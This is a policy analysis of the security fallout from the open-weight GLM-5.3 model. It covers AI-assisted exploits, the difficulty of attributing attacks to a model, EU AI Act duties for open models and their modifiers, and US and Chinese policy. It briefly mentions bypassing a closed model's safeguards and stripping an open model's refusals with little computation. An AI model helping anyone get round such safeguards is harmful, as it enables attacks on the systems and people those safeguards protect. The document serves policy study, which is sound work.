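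Amazon reported that some attackers were exploiting the flaw from 17 October, four days before the planned release. They may have found it with AI, learned of it from a leak, or recognised the importance of the 2024 finding. They could have done any of these without an open-weight model.

Several websites shut down or stopped accepting posts while they waited for the fix. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, went offline after it came under attack. Its staff used Claude to adapt the fix to older versions of PHP, then used models on their own machines to simulate attacks and test it. They had the site running again within about a day. As at Hugging Face, defenders used local models for work that involved attacking a system, but here a closed model adapted the fix.

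On 30 October Lambert reconsidered the earlier claim after these events, which also included a GitLab disclosure and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert largely stood by the claim, but was "nervous about it" and admitted that security was not an area of expertise. To Lambert, "fine" now seemed the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. Lambert gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability, but still expected people to cope, if imperfectly, and open models to help balance attack and defence.

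The revision was reasonable. The disclosures made it hard to argue that little had changed in cybersecurity, but they did not show that GLM-5.3 had caused the change. Researchers had found the PHP flaws with a closed model, so keeping GLM-5.3's weights private would not have prevented their discovery.

### Attacks and discoveries on record

Public reports up to early December 2026 fall into several groups, which headlines about AI hacking often mix together.

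| Kind of event | Examples |
|---|---|
| Serious attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 | None known publicly by 6 October, and apparently none since |
| Attacks carried out with closed models | The intrusion at Hugging Face; criminal hacking and an espionage campaign documented by Anthropic |
| Attacks in which the model, if any, is not publicly established | The PHP attacks from 17 October; the August attacks on GitLab |
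| Flaws found by defenders with closed models | Two in PHP; more than 10,000 through Project Glasswing |
| Flaws found by defenders with GLM models | 2,436 in Z.ai's register |
| Attacks built by researchers with GLM-5.3 | Six versions of Firefox |

Two reports from November add to this record but do not settle the question of open models. On 17 November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that criminals and state-backed groups were using systems of several AI agents to speed up break-ins. This is strong evidence that attackers now use AI in real attacks. But a framework is the software that coordinates the agents, and its use does not show whether the underlying model is open or closed.

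The same month, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised closed model. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that it helped find the 81 Firefox flaws and 948 exploits that raise an attacker's privileges on Linux. These figures count what defenders found, not attacks. The 948 exploits may also involve fewer than 948 flaws, since the same flaw can be exploited in more than one way.

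The public record therefore contains much better evidence of attacks with closed models than with GLM-5.3. This may be partly because many attackers still prefer closed models, which are more capable and need no expensive hardware. But the companies that run closed models can also discover and report misuse much more easily.

### Attribution without a provider's logs

A victim can usually see what an attacker did, but not which model generated the commands. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, but on 16 July it still did not know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a closed one with its safeguards bypassed. OpenAI provided the answer five days later because it knew what its own models had been doing.

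A company that hosts a model can search its records for suspicious requests, connect them to an account and compare their timing with an attack. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two cases that Anthropic documented this way. When attackers run a model on their own computers, no outside company has such records. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a seized computer, leaked messages, or instructions to the model left in malware. If attackers rent an open model from a hosting company, its logs may help if the company keeps and checks them.

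Suppose attackers carried out 50 serious attacks with private copies of GLM-5.3, and investigators had a 1% chance of identifying the model in each case. If the cases were independent, the chance that nobody would identify the model in any of them would be

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

With a 10% chance for each attack, it would fall to about 0.005. Nobody knows the true rate, so the absence of attributed attacks is weak evidence about how many there have been. That evidence is even weaker for the first month, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may take months to notice an intrusion.

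A disaster would be much easier to notice, because people would know if hospitals, payment systems and power supplies were failing widely, even if nobody could identify the model responsible. Apparently no such collapse occurred in the first three months after GLM-5.3's release. This is evidence against the most extreme predictions about open models at this level of ability, at least over that period. It is little help in judging whether theft and extortion rose moderately, since such a rise could go unnoticed among the many attacks that happen anyway.

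Researchers could look for such a rise without identifying the model used in every attack. For instance, they could measure how often attackers exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, and compare the months before and after a major open release. Closed models were also improving over those months, so an increase after August 2026 would not by itself show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. Stronger evidence would be a sudden increase in attacks on software where GLM-5.3 does well, such as Firefox, without a similar increase where it has failed, such as Chrome.

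Defenders do not need to wait for that evidence, because faster repairs protect users whichever model an attacker has. Lawfare published an argument that governments should focus on strengthening their own and private companies' systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". The argument is persuasive for GLM-5.3, which nobody can withdraw, but less so for future models, because their developers can still delay a release.

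## The EU AI Act and US policy: who answers for an open model and its derivatives

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3. Of the laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act does the most to take such decisions away from developers. It covers any company that supplies a model on the EU market, even if the company is based abroad and charges nothing, and uploading the weights to a public site counts as supplying the model.

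### Duties under the AI Act

The Act's rules for models apply to "general-purpose" ones, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For many language models, the Commission suggests estimating the total from the number of weights P and the number of training tokens D:

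operations ≈ 6 × P × D

The smallest LLaMA model, with 6.7 billion weights, was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10²² operations and puts it below the threshold. The largest, with 65 billion weights, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations and puts it above. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

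| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
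| Risk evaluation and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the assumption that outsiders can already learn from an open release much of what they would learn from the documentation. Weights reveal little about the training data, so the two duties related to copyright remain. Models that pose "systemic risk" are not exempt, because publishing their weights makes them easier to inspect but no less capable. The term means large-scale danger, for instance to public health or security, from the most capable models.

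The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards make it safe. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model in 2027 could be exempt from the duties for systemic-risk models despite having abilities that would have triggered them in 2025.

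Training computation is also a rough guide to danger. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. Based on those active weights alone, training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Post-training adds to this, so GLM-5 and its successors could be on either side of the Act's compute threshold. The Act has no 70-billion-parameter limit for full duties, although the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports one. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, and GLM-5.3's hacking results would be a good reason to consider it.

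### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission accepts terms that require users to credit the developer or to share derivatives under the same licence. It also accepts safety restrictions if they are proportionate to a significant danger and don't single out particular groups. It rejects licences that allow only research or noncommercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate agreement from large or commercial users.

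The developer can't make money from access to the model either. It may sell optional support or a premium version, but not support that users need to make the model work. It must publish the weights, a description of the architecture, and instructions that cover the model's abilities and limits. It doesn't have to publish the training code, though the Open Source Initiative's definition requires it.

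LLaMA's noncommercial licence of 2023 would fail these conditions. So would the licence for Muse Spark Open, because large companies need a separate agreement with Meta. The MIT licence of R1 and GLM-5.3 meets them, but it would not relieve Z.ai of any obligations if GLM-5.3 posed a systemic risk.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market then, such as R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. This grace period doesn't cover gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff.

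Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before these powers began.

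The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The intrusion at Hugging Face showed why these were needed. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, as quoted by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

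On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that month urging EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations, removals and fines where needed. Its signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers report, including how much computation they used.

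The best-known cases so far therefore concern closed models, for which a recall would work. A recall order for an open-weight model would reach only the developer's own copy and service. The Commission's power to demand an evaluation is much more useful for open-weight models if the Commission uses it before release. It has time to do so because developers have to notify it of large models during training.

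### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

The Act places these duties on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

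For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as any new training data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the new provider must also carry out the risk evaluations and notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

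However, modifications that use little computation can matter a great deal. Post-training R1 cost about 5% as much as training its base model. If cost is a fair guide to computation, an outside company that had turned that base model into R1 would have been far below the threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes much less computation than R1's post-training did.

Successive modifications can also add up. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. Five companies then modify it in turn, each building on the previous version and using 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A company would become a provider at one third of the original computation, or 1 × 10²⁵ operations, so each uses only half that threshold. Together they use 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 83% of the original computation.

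| Company | Computation behind the version it receives | One third of that | Its own computation | Added so far, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.17 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.67 | 0.5 | 83% |

*Computation in units of 10²⁵ operations.*

The guidelines contain no rule for adding up the work of successive modifiers. They also don't specify whether the second company's "original" is the first developer's model or the version that company received. On the second reading, shown in the table, the threshold rises with every step, so a long chain is even less likely to trigger it.

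A separate passage on measuring a model's total computation does count the training behind reused weights, including every parent of a merged model. The total for the fifth company's model would therefore be 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. But that passage doesn't make any of the five companies a provider. It also leaves the training of a teacher model out of the total for a student distilled from it.

If the companies don't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10²⁵, and all five companies become providers. The same work therefore brings full duties or none, depending on what the original developer disclosed. With open weights, the companies can often estimate the computation if they know the number of training tokens.

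The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third threshold is only an indicative test of whether a model has changed significantly. It also expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. Under the Commission's assumptions about the speed of an H100 chip, 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $11 million at $4 an hour. Five companies in a row are unlikely to make modifications that large today, but chains of much smaller modifications are common.

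Regulators could close this gap by counting all the computation added since the last provider. The third company would then exceed the threshold, with a running total of 1.5 × 10²⁵. This would be somewhat unfair to that company, which did no more than the first two. It would also require a reliable record of each model's ancestry and training, which Hugging Face's optional parent field doesn't provide. The rule would still miss changes that take little computation but have large effects. For that reason, a modifier who trains a model specifically for hacking should probably have to test it regardless of the computation used.

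### US policy since 2024

In July 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting open weights, which left the question to the states. California's legislature passed SB 1047 that August. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and it made the original developer responsible for both the model and its "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies and copies that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

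Anyone who fine-tuned a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for a new covered model. The final text would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which addressed an early worry that the duty would extend to copies they no longer held. Developers would still have had to consider before release what others might do with the weights, which amounts to a worst-case test like the one OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss.

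SB 1047 would have left a smaller gap in responsibility than the EU's rule, because the original developer would have answered for small modifications. It would also have placed a heavier burden on that developer, who couldn't supervise the people making those modifications. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

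Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026 it has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law has no clauses on derivatives like those in SB 1047, and it doesn't forbid any release. A developer must count its own later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations, but the wording is unclear about how this applies to someone who fine-tunes another company's model.

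The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models, arguing that they could become global standards in business and research. It left developers to decide whether to release weights, and proposed helping start-ups and academics get computing power. It also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

By 2026, the debate in Washington was mainly about Chinese models that Americans were already using. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* describes several measures the administration was considering. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report with their own recommendations.

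| Measure | What it asks of open weights | Reach over a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Care to prevent severe harm from the model and its derivatives | On paper, for very large models |
| SB 53 (in force) | Published reports and, for large companies, a safety framework | On paper, for very large models |
| AI Action Plan | Nothing before release | None |
| Trade restrictions through the Entity List | Nothing directly | Can limit its access to American technology |
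| Advisories and public pressure | Caution from American companies that use Chinese models | Indirect, through lost customers |
| Executive order on government use | Agencies avoid certain open models | Indirect, through lost customers |
| House committees' recommendations | American alternatives, better knowledge of which models are in use, shared threat information | Proposed penalties for illicit distillation |

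The American Action Forum expects that putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List would stop Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. This seems doubtful for weights that are already public, since the list mainly restricts exports to the listed company. Z.ai is already listed under its older name, Zhipu, but Hugging Face still ran its GLM-5.2 model.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace that equipment. The committee thinks AI models are harder to deal with, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. Its investigators asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. The comparison is fair with regard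 to tracing, but a model that runs on a company's own machines doesn't need to contact its developer, so it doesn't give Beijing the same opportunities as connected equipment. The remaining dangers include hidden behaviour in the weights and dependence on future releases.

### China's position

China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the US House Homeland Security Committee. The committee, which is part of a rival government, sees China's open releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and points to state investment funds and subsidised computing power. Chinese laboratories also have ordinary commercial reasons to give models away, as Meta did with Llama.

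China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and do not directly govern weights downloaded abroad. Chinese developers have therefore had wide discretion over what they release and when. Some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and models released on that condition would not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption.

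Beijing may not support open release indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it might restrict releases to protect strategic interests, and the House committees write that it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. According to Huxiu, Chinese developers that commit to the EU market may prompt China to limit exports of weights, while those that stay away face higher compliance costs and lose influence over the rules.

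Roughly 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by early August, including Lenovo but no major Chinese model developer. European companies are still adopting Chinese models. Siemens has built Qwen into some of its industrial software, and Huxiu reports that an American export restriction that briefly took Claude Fable 5 offline in June made European customers more wary of depending on closed American models.

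### Armed groups and international policy

National rules do little about armed groups that can download a model anywhere. On 17 November UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026). The report finds a growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious non-state actors, and concludes that policy has not kept pace.

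UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* notes that the principles governments agreed in 2019 for autonomous weapons mention the risk of terrorist groups acquiring such weapons. The institute's project examines whether existing non-proliferation and arms control agreements could help. Those agreements work best for things that are scarce and that inspectors can count, such as enriched uranium. A file that anyone can copy is neither scarce nor countable, so an agreement would have to apply before release or to something physical, such as chips or the materials for a weapon.

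### Whom to regulate

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Different parties trained the model, built the tool, and committed the crime. The case is evidence that open-weight models are now used in serious attacks, although the attacker may have used the model through a hosted service.

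Criminal law already applies to an attacker who breaks into a bank, but prosecutors can act only after the harm, and only if they can identify and arrest the attacker. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* therefore also looks for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to an attack.

Regulation of large models should start with developers, because few companies can train such models, and those that do know the most about them and are the only ones who can prevent their release. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe, judged against thresholds that government AI safety institutes help set. They point out that one company can currently publish a model much like one that another has withheld as too dangerous. However, a government has little power over a foreign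 developer with no offices or customers in its territory.

Those who modify open models are much harder to regulate. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and most could not afford a safety evaluation. If their legal duties depend on which model they started from, they also have a reason to leave the parent model field blank. A ban based on a model's purpose is easier to apply, as with Britain's offence of making models designed to produce child abuse images. Such a ban works less well for hacking, because a security company and a criminal may want the same modification.

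Hosting sites can act on models even when the developers are abroad. The EU's guidelines treat the uploader, not the site, as the provider, but regulators could give sites more limited duties. Because a few repositories account for nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads, a site could check the ancestry of its most popular models and remove the worst derivatives without reviewing everything. Some removed files would reappear elsewhere, as happened after Civitai banned models of real people.

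Computing providers could help oversee the largest projects. SB 1047 would have required them to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A similar rule could reveal the $11 million modifications in the example above, but not someone who removes a model's refusals in a few minutes. A customer who rents six chips to run GLM-5.3 also looks like thousands of legitimate ones, and strict monitoring would take away those customers' privacy.

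The United States and the EU have limited options before a model like GLM-5.3 is released. They can make testing a condition of access to their markets and hosting sites, and Z.ai might accept that to keep its foreign customers. If it refused, it could still publish the weights from China, and the United States and the EU could influence that decision only through an agreement with Beijing.
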